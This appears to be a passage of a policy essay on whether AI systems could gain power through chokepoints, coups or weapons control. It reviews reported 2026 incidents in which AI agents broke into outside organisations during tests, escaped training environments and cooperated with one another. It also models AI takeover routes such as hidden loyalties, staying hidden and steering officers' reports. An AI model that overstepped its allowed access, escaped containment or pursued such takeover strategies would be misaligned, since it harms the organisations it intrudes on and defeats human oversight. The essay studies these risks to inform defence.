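In the July attack, OpenAI's agents also got into accounts on four online services besides Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

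Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests were about cybersecurity, so the models were presumably pursuing their assigned tasks, but against targets that should have been out of reach. Some of the tests took place in April, three months or more before the disclosure. Anthropic says it found the breaches itself, and Meta says the same about similar behaviour by its own systems, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

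In Australia, agents got into the reporting service for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists this among incidents that happened during training or evaluation, along with one in which agents altered another organisation's database. The Medicare case was probably less serious than the name suggests, because a statistics service can reveal how often doctors bill for a procedure, but an intruder can't use it to stop their payments. Altering a database is more serious, because other people may act on the false information.

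California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, also mentions Australian government websites. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

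In one of the alleged incidents, on 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already strengthened its security, and its systems detected this within minutes, much faster than in July. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Two hours is a long time for an agent that can reach a payment network, so fast detection is reassuring only if a person or another program can act on the alert.

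### What has happened since October?

Most of the cases reported since October appear to involve people using AI to attack others, so they are evidence of what AI agents can do, but not of what AI systems would do to pursue their own goals.

In the most relevant case, an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reported in November. The human operator chose the targets and occasionally checked in with messages as short as "Go on". When security software blocked the agent, it changed its approach without asking. It claimed to have reached subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records, though it isn't clear whether anyone has confirmed this with the victims. The article describes losses of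 data but no loss of telephone or internet service.

Other attacks have been much faster. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI tool for breaking into networks, which in some cases had let attackers go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers had used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they broke into a cloud backup service, a kind of chokepoint through which they could reach more than 2,250 of its customers. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* adds that reports have linked ARTEX to a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA, but investigators haven't confirmed the link.

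One report does describe disruption. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that AI agents had copied an unnamed company's data and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes, and that the company took about four and a half hours to notice. Nobody has independently verified his account, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*. In December the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous AI agent that was trying to steal its cloud credentials, but related attacks got such credentials from two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

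### How much power did the agents gain?

OpenAI and Anthropic are still tiny compared with the world economy, and the agents in these tests had no money or legal standing of their own, but the agents still got administrator access at another company. AI's small share of output is therefore a poor reason to expect that it can't get into important systems. Anyone who thinks AI must run most of the economy to hold power has to explain why that access wouldn't turn into power.

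The incidents give that explanation some support. None of the agents in the companies' tests gained lasting control of a system, and none made a demand. People did change their behaviour, but in ways that made the agents' aims harder to achieve. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training. The agents also had unusually favourable conditions in July, with safeguards off and a great deal of computing power. Hugging Face is also not a bank or a power station, though many AI developers depend on it.

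The AI agents may have been able to make demands, but they were trying to pass a test, and threatening Hugging Face would not have helped them do so. We can't tell from these cases how an agent with larger aims would have used the same access.

Reported intrusions are also a biased sample, because people can only report the ones they find. The agents at Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded actions and made little effort to avoid human attention. Volt Typhoon was careful and went unnoticed in some networks for years. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the July attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. A quieter agent could already have a great deal of access. It would still face the harder steps from access to disruption and control, but it could prepare for them without anyone trying to remove it.

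### Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

Many security specialists would reply that the models that help attackers find weaknesses can help defenders find them too. Defenders also have some advantages, since they can give a model full access to their own systems, search for flaws before an attacker does, and protect every user of a program by fixing a flaw once.

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. After the July attack, OpenAI used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws. It also plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, after a first period limited to a small group of testers.

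AI was just as useful once the attack on Hugging Face had begun. The company used AI agents to go through the full record of the intruders' actions and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because the safeguards on the commercial models it tried couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal, and blocked the attackers' commands from being processed. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Rules meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers can evidently also slow down defenders while they are responding to an attack.

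Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, which weakens the defenders' reply. The agent that attacked the European telecoms provider used two flaws, one public since 2013 and the other since 2020. Using AI to find new flaws would not have helped there, because somebody still had to install the fixes. Operators of power stations and water systems are often slow to install updates, since one that goes wrong can shut down the plant. AI could make new software much safer while old infrastructure stays easy to break into.

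Defensive AI probably does more to prevent control than to prevent access. An intruder needs only one neglected machine to get in, but to keep control it has to survive every search the owners make, and AI makes those searches faster and cheaper. This assumes the defending AI is on the owners' side. If a company used one model both to run its systems and to watch for intruders, the copies keeping watch might help the copies running the systems, much as the agents at OpenAI helped their "peers". Using a different developer's model to keep watch would reduce that risk. Hugging Face used a different developer's model in July, though only because its first choices had refused the work.

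## Could control of weapons stand in for economic weight?

In most of the cases so far, people could take a system back because they could physically reach the machines. Engineers could pull out cables, and police could walk into a data centre. An actor that controlled weapons might be able to stop them.

Control of weapons is a direct test of the view that AI would need to run most of the economy to hold power, because armed forces are a small part of most economies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending in 2024 at about 2.5 percent of world GDP. If control of the armed forces were enough to take control of the rest of the economy, that view would be wrong.

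### Does the larger economy win?

Wars are expensive, so a larger economy should help a country win them. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that power comes from a country's net resources, meaning what it has left to spend after feeding, policing and looking after its people. He thinks GDP overstates the power of populous countries because it counts what a large population produces but not what it costs.

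Nobody has good figures for net resources over the past two centuries, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a stand-in. China lost the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century even though, as Beckley notes, it had more than twice Britain's GDP, and 800,000 troops against the 7,000 that Britain sent. If China had exactly twice Britain's GDP and 15 times its population, its GDP per head was 2/15 of Britain's, and its score was 2 × 2/15, or about 0.27, of Britain's. Britain therefore looks almost four times as strong as China on Beckley's measure, despite having half the GDP.

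Beckley tested the measure on several long rivalries, including Japan and China, and the United States and the Soviet Union, and on the outcomes of wars and disputes since the early nineteenth century. It predicted the winner more often than GDP did, and also did better than a standard index of national capability based on factors such as population, steel production and the number of soldiers. In an earlier study of 381 battles fought since 1900, he found that income per head was the best single predictor of victory, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). The magazine also reports that defence budgets, troop numbers and stocks of equipment have done no better than chance in studies of battles.

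This counts against using share of output as a measure of military strength, but economic strength still matters, since the winners were mostly rich. On Beckley's formula, a country with a tenth of its rival's output needs ten times the output per head to match it. The formula can't be applied to AI systems, which have no population, but the reasoning behind it might still apply. An army of machines would need no pensions or schools, so more of its resources would be available for fighting.

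The outcome of a particular war is harder to predict than the average outcome across many wars. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, attributes this to doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to project power at a distance, none of which GDP captures. In Afghanistan, the Taliban outlasted the United States and its allies, which were far ahead on both GDP and Beckley's measure.

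### Why do coups succeed with so few soldiers?

Control of an army can also change hands without a war. In a coup, an often small part of the armed forces moves against a government that formally commands all of them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*, and interviewed coup participants for about 300 hours.

Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh sees a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers care most about not ending up on the losing side. Singh rejects the common ideas that the side with more firepower wins, as in a battle, or that the side with more public support wins, as in an election.

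Suppose a colonel has to choose between joining a coup and staying loyal. Joining is worth 1 to him if the coup succeeds and −10 if it fails, because he would go to prison. Staying loyal is worth 1 if the government survives and −5 if it falls. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worth p − 10(1 − p) and staying loyal is worth (1 − p) − 5p. Joining is better when p is above 11/17, or about 65 percent. If every colonel puts the chance at 70 percent, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if they all put it at 60 percent, they stay loyal and it fails.

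This calculation leaves out the colonel's opinion of the government. Even if he badly wants the government to survive, that gives him little reason to side with it if his own choice hardly affects the outcome.

Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that a coup has to appear inevitable, so plotters seize the main television or radio stations and shut down the ones they aren't using. Orbach (2017) makes the same point in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, writing that a claim of victory can be self-fulfilling. This helps explain why coups tend to involve little bloodshed. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

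The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than the evidence from interviews. It consists of two patterns: coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior officers, and coups succeed more often where earlier coups succeeded. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, objects that rank could matter simply because a general commands more troops than a captain.

Seizing broadcasters doesn't always make a coup succeed. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers entered the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but President Erdoğan went on live television by video call and asked people to go out into the streets, and the coup failed. That may only show that the plotters missed a channel, which is roughly Singh's view. A 1967 attempt in Ghana is harder to explain this way. According to The Strategy Bridge, the plotters controlled the message but lost when mid-level officers loyal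 to the government arrested them.

The colonel's sum can include this kind of loyalty. If keeping his oath is worth d to him whatever happens, he joins only when p is above (11 + d)/17. Once d reaches 6, he won't join even if success is certain. A coup therefore depends on how many officers are loyal in this way, as well as on who holds the radio station.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. An updated version of their data contains 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, according to *Coups and regimes*. The rate varies widely between countries: plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which runs from 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successes, 408 failed attempts and 281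 conspiracies. Its success rate is 54 percent, or 41 percent if conspiracies are counted as attempts.

Plotters mostly wait until they expect to win, so neither figure shows how likely a randomly chosen group of soldiers would be to succeed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that the expected chance of success affects whether anyone tries. Seven days in power is also a low standard for success in a report about lasting power.

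Even so, coups are strong evidence that power over a country doesn't require a large share of its output. Plotters typically own almost none of the economy when they seize power, but they do hold positions inside the state. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers and other members of the state apparatus, so their data shows only how often insiders succeed. The state gives a colonel authority over his regiment, and in a coup he uses that authority against the government. An AI system would need a comparable position before it could do the same.

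### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest is the harder case for the output-share view, because conquerors start outside the society they take over. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three examples from the early sixteenth century to answer a claim Kokotajlo had heard from several people, including Grace. In his summary, they claimed that an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world.

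Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby and felt he had little to fear.

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's outposts in the Indian Ocean, is the closest precedent for the chokepoint view, because he planned to seize strategic ports and shut others out of the trade between Asia and Europe. Kokotajlo says that Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, was often heavily outnumbered and had completed the plan by 1513. The last claim overstates his success, because he failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Although the Portuguese held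 several other chokepoints, they couldn't close the Red Sea without Aden, and large quantities of spices later reached the Mediterranean by that route again.

Historians object to describing the American conquests as victories of a few hundred men, partly because most of the fighters weren't Spanish. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and came back with tens of thousands of local allies. Matthew Restall emphasizes these allies in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In Peru, the Incas had just fought a civil war, and Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how Pizarro used their divisions to find allies on his way to Cuzco.

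The other objection is that disease helped the Spanish win. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and badly weakened the Aztec army, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight in the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, or other Europeans in Africa or Asia. But as one reader answered, Afonso took ports and did not conquer civilisations, so the example that disease can't explain is also the least dramatic.

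Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. His cases are also all successes, and they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528, marched about 300 men inland and lost nearly all of them. Four members of the expedition eventually reached Spanish territory in Mexico on foot.

The objection about allies matters more for AI than the one about disease. It suggests that a small force would need allies as well as weapons, but not that it would need to produce most of the economy's output, since Cortés still ended up ruling people who had vastly outproduced his expedition. The Tlaxcalans understandably used the Spaniards to beat an old enemy that seemed a bigger or more immediate threat. Governments and companies that were each using AI to get ahead of a rival could make a similar mistake.

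After the conquest, the Spanish crown granted conquerors the right to collect tribute and labour from particular communities, and local lords often kept collecting them. The conquerors' share of output rose because they had taken power.

### What would AI change about a coup?

A person attempting a coup has to persuade other people to help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove most of this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopted, which would serve the state until they were told to stop. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it before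 anyone else had an equivalent.

All of these would change the colonel's calculation. A machine built to obey one person would do so regardless of who was likely to win. If such machines made up a fifth of an army, a plotter who controlled them would start with a fifth of the force certain to follow him, and everyone else would know it. That might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene, according to Forethought. Measured by military spending, a fifth of the world's armed forces would account for about half of 1 percent of world GDP.

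The main objection is that nobody has to build machines that would take part in a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and making sure that no single person can command them all. If this worked, a coup would be harder than it is today, because soldiers can be bribed or frightened and a well-trained system might not be. A government that wanted loyal machines would have to get them past the auditors, which would be a real obstacle only in some countries.

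The argument so far is about human leaders who use AI, and it doesn't automatically apply to AI that acts for itself. An AI would find it harder to win officers' support. Officers follow a general partly because they can imagine their colleagues doing the same. Few would expect the rest of the army to follow a rogue AI, so p would be close to zero for any part of the coup that relied on people. The AI also couldn't easily promise officers promotions.

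In other respects, an AI system would be better placed than human plotters. Human plotters have to approach people one by one, and anyone they approach might inform on them. Copies of one model might not need to approach each other, or might start cooperating as readily as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An AI system could also work through a person. It could help an ambitious general take power and make itself impossible to dismiss, and the officers would not see that it was involved.

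One reader of *AI-enabled coups* thought the two dangers were probably connected because people who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it to seize power, and they can hardly use other people to watch it when the point was to do without other people. The same reader thought that if an AI took over a country on somebody's orders and then handed that person power, it would be a hopeful sign that its developers had succeeded in making it obedient. That would do little to help everyone else in the country. It would also be weak evidence of obedience, because an AI with its own aims might hand over the office but keep control of the army.

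### How much have armed forces delegated to AI?

Governments publish their rules on military AI more readily than they publish what happens in practice. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

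Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect and fire at an incoming missile by themselves, because a crew would be too slow. People set the limits and switch the gun on. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, which also rely heavily on automatic identification, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The crews were there to prevent such mistakes, but they had little time to question the system's identifications.

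The war in Ukraine has made some drones more autonomous. Both sides jam radio signals, and a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can finish the flight alone. Manufacturers have therefore given some of these drones software that follows a target after a person has picked it. The person still makes the decision, but has to make it earlier in the flight and can't reverse it once contact is lost.

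AI also helps choose targets. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer told the magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, the AI system made most of the decision even though a person approved every strike.

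Governments have been firmer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement is short, has no means of enforcement, and doesn't cover AI that might process a warning of attack before the warning reaches a president.

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department quarrelled publicly over who sets these limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Developers have an incentive to be less cautious, because one that insists on restrictions can lose the contract to one that doesn't, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

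The AI systems that governments have described recommend targets, steer a single weapon or defend a ship. None of these roles gives an AI command of an army. An AI that misused one of them could kill people, perhaps a great many, but it couldn't occupy a capital. On Singh's account, a role in the headquarters might be more worrying. Officers decide what to do partly from reports of what other units are doing, and if an army used AI to compile and pass on those reports, one system could influence what all its officers believed. No government has said how much of this work it has handed over to AI.

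### Who would keep the weapons working?

Successful coup-makers take over a working economy because most people go back to work. Farmers keep growing the food that soldiers eat, and refineries keep producing fuel for their lorries. An AI system that took a country by force would also need people to go back to work, at least until machines could do their jobs.

The Afghan air force shows how quickly weapons lose their value without maintenance. It had modern aircraft and trained pilots but relied on foreign contractors for repairs. American trainers estimated in early 2021 that without the contractors, none of its aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. The contractors left that summer, and the government fell in August. The government had other weaknesses, so the grounded aircraft only partly explain its fall.

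Even the best-supplied forces struggle to keep their weapons working. The US Government Accountability Office found that in March 2023 the F-35, the most advanced American fighter in wide use, could fly and carry out at least one of its missions only about 55 percent of the time. Cheap drones need far less repair, but armies use them up by the thousand, so someone has to keep manufacturing replacements.

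A larger economy doesn't automatically produce more ammunition, however. In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, and it delivered about half of them. According to a NATO estimate reported by CNN in March 2024, Russia was making about 3 million shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine, even though their combined economies were more than 20 times the size of Russia's. The number of shell factories mattered more than GDP over a year or two, but over ten years the larger economies could build as many factories as they liked. An AI system that seized weapons would therefore have its best chance before its opponents could expand production, and would be in trouble if they survived that long.

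Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because they can deter attacks without being fired. North Korea's economy is well under a tenth of 1 percent of world output, yet its weapons have made other countries very reluctant to attack it. They have not enabled it to take over South Korea or get sanctions lifted, and it depends on China for most of its trade. In the terms used earlier, it has considerable power to block but hardly any power to rule beyond its borders. An AI system with a similar arsenal might be able to keep people away from its data centres, but it would still have to buy spare parts from others.

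## How long can a chokepoint be held by an actor that depends on others?

Iran produces less than half of 1 percent of world GDP, but when it closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it cut much richer countries off from supplies they needed. Iran's own income also depended on the strait, because it exports most of its oil that way. An AI system that seized a chokepoint would have a similar problem, because it would run on electricity and machines that people supply.

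### What did closing the Strait of Hormuz win?

On 28 February the United States and Israel launched an air war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours Iran's Revolutionary Guards were warning ships by radio to stay out of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The Guards attacked merchant ships and laid mines. Insurers withdrew cover from 5 March, which made the voyage too risky for most shipowners. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero, and Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, peaked at $126 a barrel.

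Iran was soon closer to controlling shipping than to merely disrupting it. It let through ships from countries it regarded as friendly, including seven Malaysian vessels in April, and reportedly charged others up to $2 million each. But its permission did not guarantee safe passage. That same month, its gunboats fired on a tanker and a container ship that it had already cleared to cross.

American war aims shifted between changing Iran's government, ending its nuclear programme and disarming it. Edward Fishman writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* that by June President Trump's overriding aim was to reopen the strait. On 17 June he signed a memorandum that gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for safe passage. By the following week, Brent had dropped below $79, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil falls more than 3% after Iran,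 US signal peace deal progress* (2026). Iran, which has a tiny share of world output, had taken 109 days to get the United States to make concessions for safe passage, which had required none in February.

The deal lasted three weeks. It let ships pass without charge for only 60 days and left the strait's "future administration" to Iran and Oman. Iran took this to mean it had the right to keep regulating traffic, and attacked ships that ignored its rules. The United States restored sanctions on Iranian oil on 7 July, and the truce collapsed the next day.

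Iranian officials had hoped to earn up to $40 billion a year in fees, about as much as the country's oil exports brought in. At the 2025 average of 138 ships a day, that would be a little under $800,000 per ship. Charged on oil alone, the fees would have come to about $5.50 a barrel, far less than the closure added to the price. Buyers could have afforded that, but the United States would not accept that Iran had the right to decide who crossed.

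### How did other countries get around it?

The United States also had a chokepoint, because it could stop ships outside Iran's ports. Its navy did so from 13 April until the day after Trump signed the memorandum, and again from 14 July. Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, counted at least 26 ships that got past the first blockade in its first week. The second was much tighter. In The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes*, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimates that Iran had lost nearly all its exports, about 2 million barrels a day, which would be worth $190 million at $95 a barrel. He put the world's total loss at about 5 million barrels a day, so Iran bore two-fifths of it. Relative to its size, Iran was losing far more than the countries it was trying to coerce.

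Meanwhile, its neighbours found other routes for exporting their oil. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has one to a port outside the strait. The tracking company Kpler estimated that in mid-October the Middle East exported more than 24 million barrels a day, slightly more than before the war. About 14 million still went through Hormuz, or 82 percent of the earlier flow. These figures imply that exports by other routes had grown from about 6 million to 10 million barrels a day.

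Many of the ships still using the strait concealed their crossings. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reported only a dozen visible crossings by commodity vessels on one September weekend, but producers were also exporting on tankers with their transponders off. Other ships sailed under American protection, and the US military counted more than 4,000 such crossings within a few months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude (International Business Times Australia, *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*). Shippers also moved crude onto smaller tankers because Iran was targeting the largest ones (UA.News, *More than 26 tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz daily*).

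A spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards disputed that oil was flowing through Hormuz again and said that supplies came from pipelines and emergency reserves. He had a point about the reserves, since the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve fell to its lowest level since records began in 1982. Reserves are finite, so Iran would have been in a much stronger position if it had been able to keep the strait fully shut until they ran out.

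### Where did things stand in December?

By early December Iran could still make the Strait of Hormuz dangerous, but it could not close it. Attacks had hit 17 tankers between 1 and 26 November. US naval data showed about 32 assisted crossings a day, compared with 138 ships on an average day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). On 3 December EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported that traffic visible by transponder had almost disappeared. Yet Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) reported that Gulf oil exports in November were above 80 percent of their pre-war level. The public trackers therefore made the closure look more effective than it was.

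Oil prices followed the same pattern. Brent rose above $110 in October on fears that the war would escalate, then fell about 20 percent in November, according to International Business Times Australia's *Oil Prices Jump Over $1 as Tanker Attacks and Mine Claims*. It was near $95 in early December. But the recovery was fragile. Minval Politika's *Ормузский пролив теряет танкеры на фоне атак Ирана*, citing the Financial Times, reports that 37 oil tankers crossed the Strait of Hormuz in the week to 18 November, down from 52 the week before.

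Iran was offering to open the Strait of Hormuz within two days if the United States lifted its blockade, exempted Iranian oil from sanctions and released frozen funds, according to UA.News' *Brent oil rises nearly 5% after Iran's statements on mines near Hormuz*. The United States began the blockade only after Iran had closed the strait, so Iran was partly bargaining to get back what it had in February. Neither side had accepted the other's terms, and they had not settled who would regulate the strait.

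Fishman argued in July that Iran had shown it could ward off the world's most powerful military. That claim now looks too strong, since American strikes resumed the same week. Iran did get some toll income and three weeks of sanctions relief, and it gave other countries more reason to avoid attacking it. But it lost most of its oil revenue and gave its neighbours a reason to depend less on the strait. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) reports that the Saudi and Abu Dhabi state oil companies will probably store more oil close to their customers. A second closure would then do less damage in its first months, which is when the first closure did the most.

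The case also shows why modelled losses can overstate leverage. The estimate that closing Hormuz would cost 2.8 percent of world GDP assumed that only a tenth of the trade would get through for a year. The actual closure was that severe for a few months at most.

### Why did China's rare-earth controls work better?

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to stop a Chicago car plant for a week.

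The United States imported only $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, or about 0.0006 percent of its GDP. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such a cheap input can matter so much. Even a large rise in its price barely changes the cost of a car, so a threat to charge more would be weak, but a carmaker can't sell a car without the part. This is an extreme case of the low elasticity of substitution in the worked example.

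China won concessions. In June 2025 the United States agreed to lift curbs on exports to China, including chip-design software and ethane. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and three weeks later the two countries agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. Rare earths were probably a large reason for the American retreat, but not the only one, because the tariffs were also hurting American importers.

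Countries have been slow to replace Chinese rare earths. Japan bought about 90 percent of its rare earths from China when China restricted sales to it in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent from China. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to support a large new magnet factory, which was due to open in 2028. Akimitsu finds that for minerals like these, ownership of refineries is much more concentrated than ownership of deposits. Other countries can therefore break China's hold by building plants, but this takes years.

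China also had advantages that Iran lacked. It could grant or refuse each export licence, so it could punish one buyer and keep selling to the rest. Naval escorts could not get rare earths past Chinese customs. The lost sales were trivial for the world's second-largest economy, which could also respond to tariffs with its own. The case shows that control of a tiny market can give an actor large leverage, but a small actor that tried the same thing would have far less protection from retaliation.

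### How much can a holder demand?

How quickly people adapt sets a rough ceiling on what they would pay to end a cutoff. Suppose a cutoff costs a country $10 billion in the first month. If the country adapts quickly enough to halve its loss each month, its losses will total at most $20 billion, however long the cutoff lasts. If its loss shrinks by only a tenth each month, the maximum is $100 billion, which gives the holder five times as much leverage. In both cases, the maximum is the first month's loss divided by the fraction by which the loss shrinks each month.

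Repair can be much faster than substitution. On 23 December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers opened circuit breakers at dozens of Ukrainian substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the power companies' networks for months and had planned to make recovery difficult. They wiped computers, ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, and flooded a call centre so that customers couldn't report the failure. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

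The control rooms were still not fully working more than two months later. The hackers had done lasting damage to the automation but not to the electricity supply, because people who knew how could still work the breakers by hand. A more automated grid, with fewer such people, would have taken longer to restore. An AI system that wanted to hold a grid for weeks would therefore benefit whenever a power company removed manual controls to save money.

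### What would an AI need from people?

Iran at least had its own territory, army and food. An AI system would need people for nearly everything it runs on, and some of its suppliers are very hard to replace. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares of a market. A single supplier with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. US regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

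| What is supplied | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

A bank can choose among a dozen providers of AI models, but those providers all depend on one company for the machines that print their chips, and mostly on one other company to package the chips. People currently hold much better chokepoints over AI than AI holds over them. If several providers relied on copies of one model, the first row would understate AI's position, but the other rows would stay the same.

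These chokepoints act at very different speeds. A ban on new chips would not stop the chips already running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 220 failures of the chips or their memory in 54 days. If every failure were permanent and nothing were repaired, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would still work after seven years. Losing electricity or cooling would stop them much sooner. A data centre typically stores enough diesel for a day or a few days of backup power, and its chips overheat within minutes if the cooling stops.

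Cutting the power would also harm people, because the same data centres serve hospitals, shops and ministries. People could exploit an AI system's dependence on others only once they knew what to switch off. While it stayed hidden, it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to keep it running, because grid workers would keep the electricity on for everyone else.

Some people who worry about AI takeover think that AI's dependence on humans could end suddenly. In one thought experiment, every human dies, but one AI as clever as a great scientist survives on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it can steer. It collects chips and panels from empty houses and uses each set to run another copy of itself. Solar panels can last 30 years, so it would have decades to rebuild an industry. Sceptics reply that a capable AI would need far more computing than that, and that big data centres rely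 on grids that would fail within days or weeks without staff. The dispute is mostly about how much computing a very capable AI needs. The sceptics are right about today's systems, since the leading models need racks of specialised chips and no two robots can build another robot.

### Can developers still switch their systems off?

In 2026, AI developers were able to pause work on their own models, and they did so several times. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found breaches of its own, halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got out of its training environment, OpenAI said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use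 that let them operate tools.

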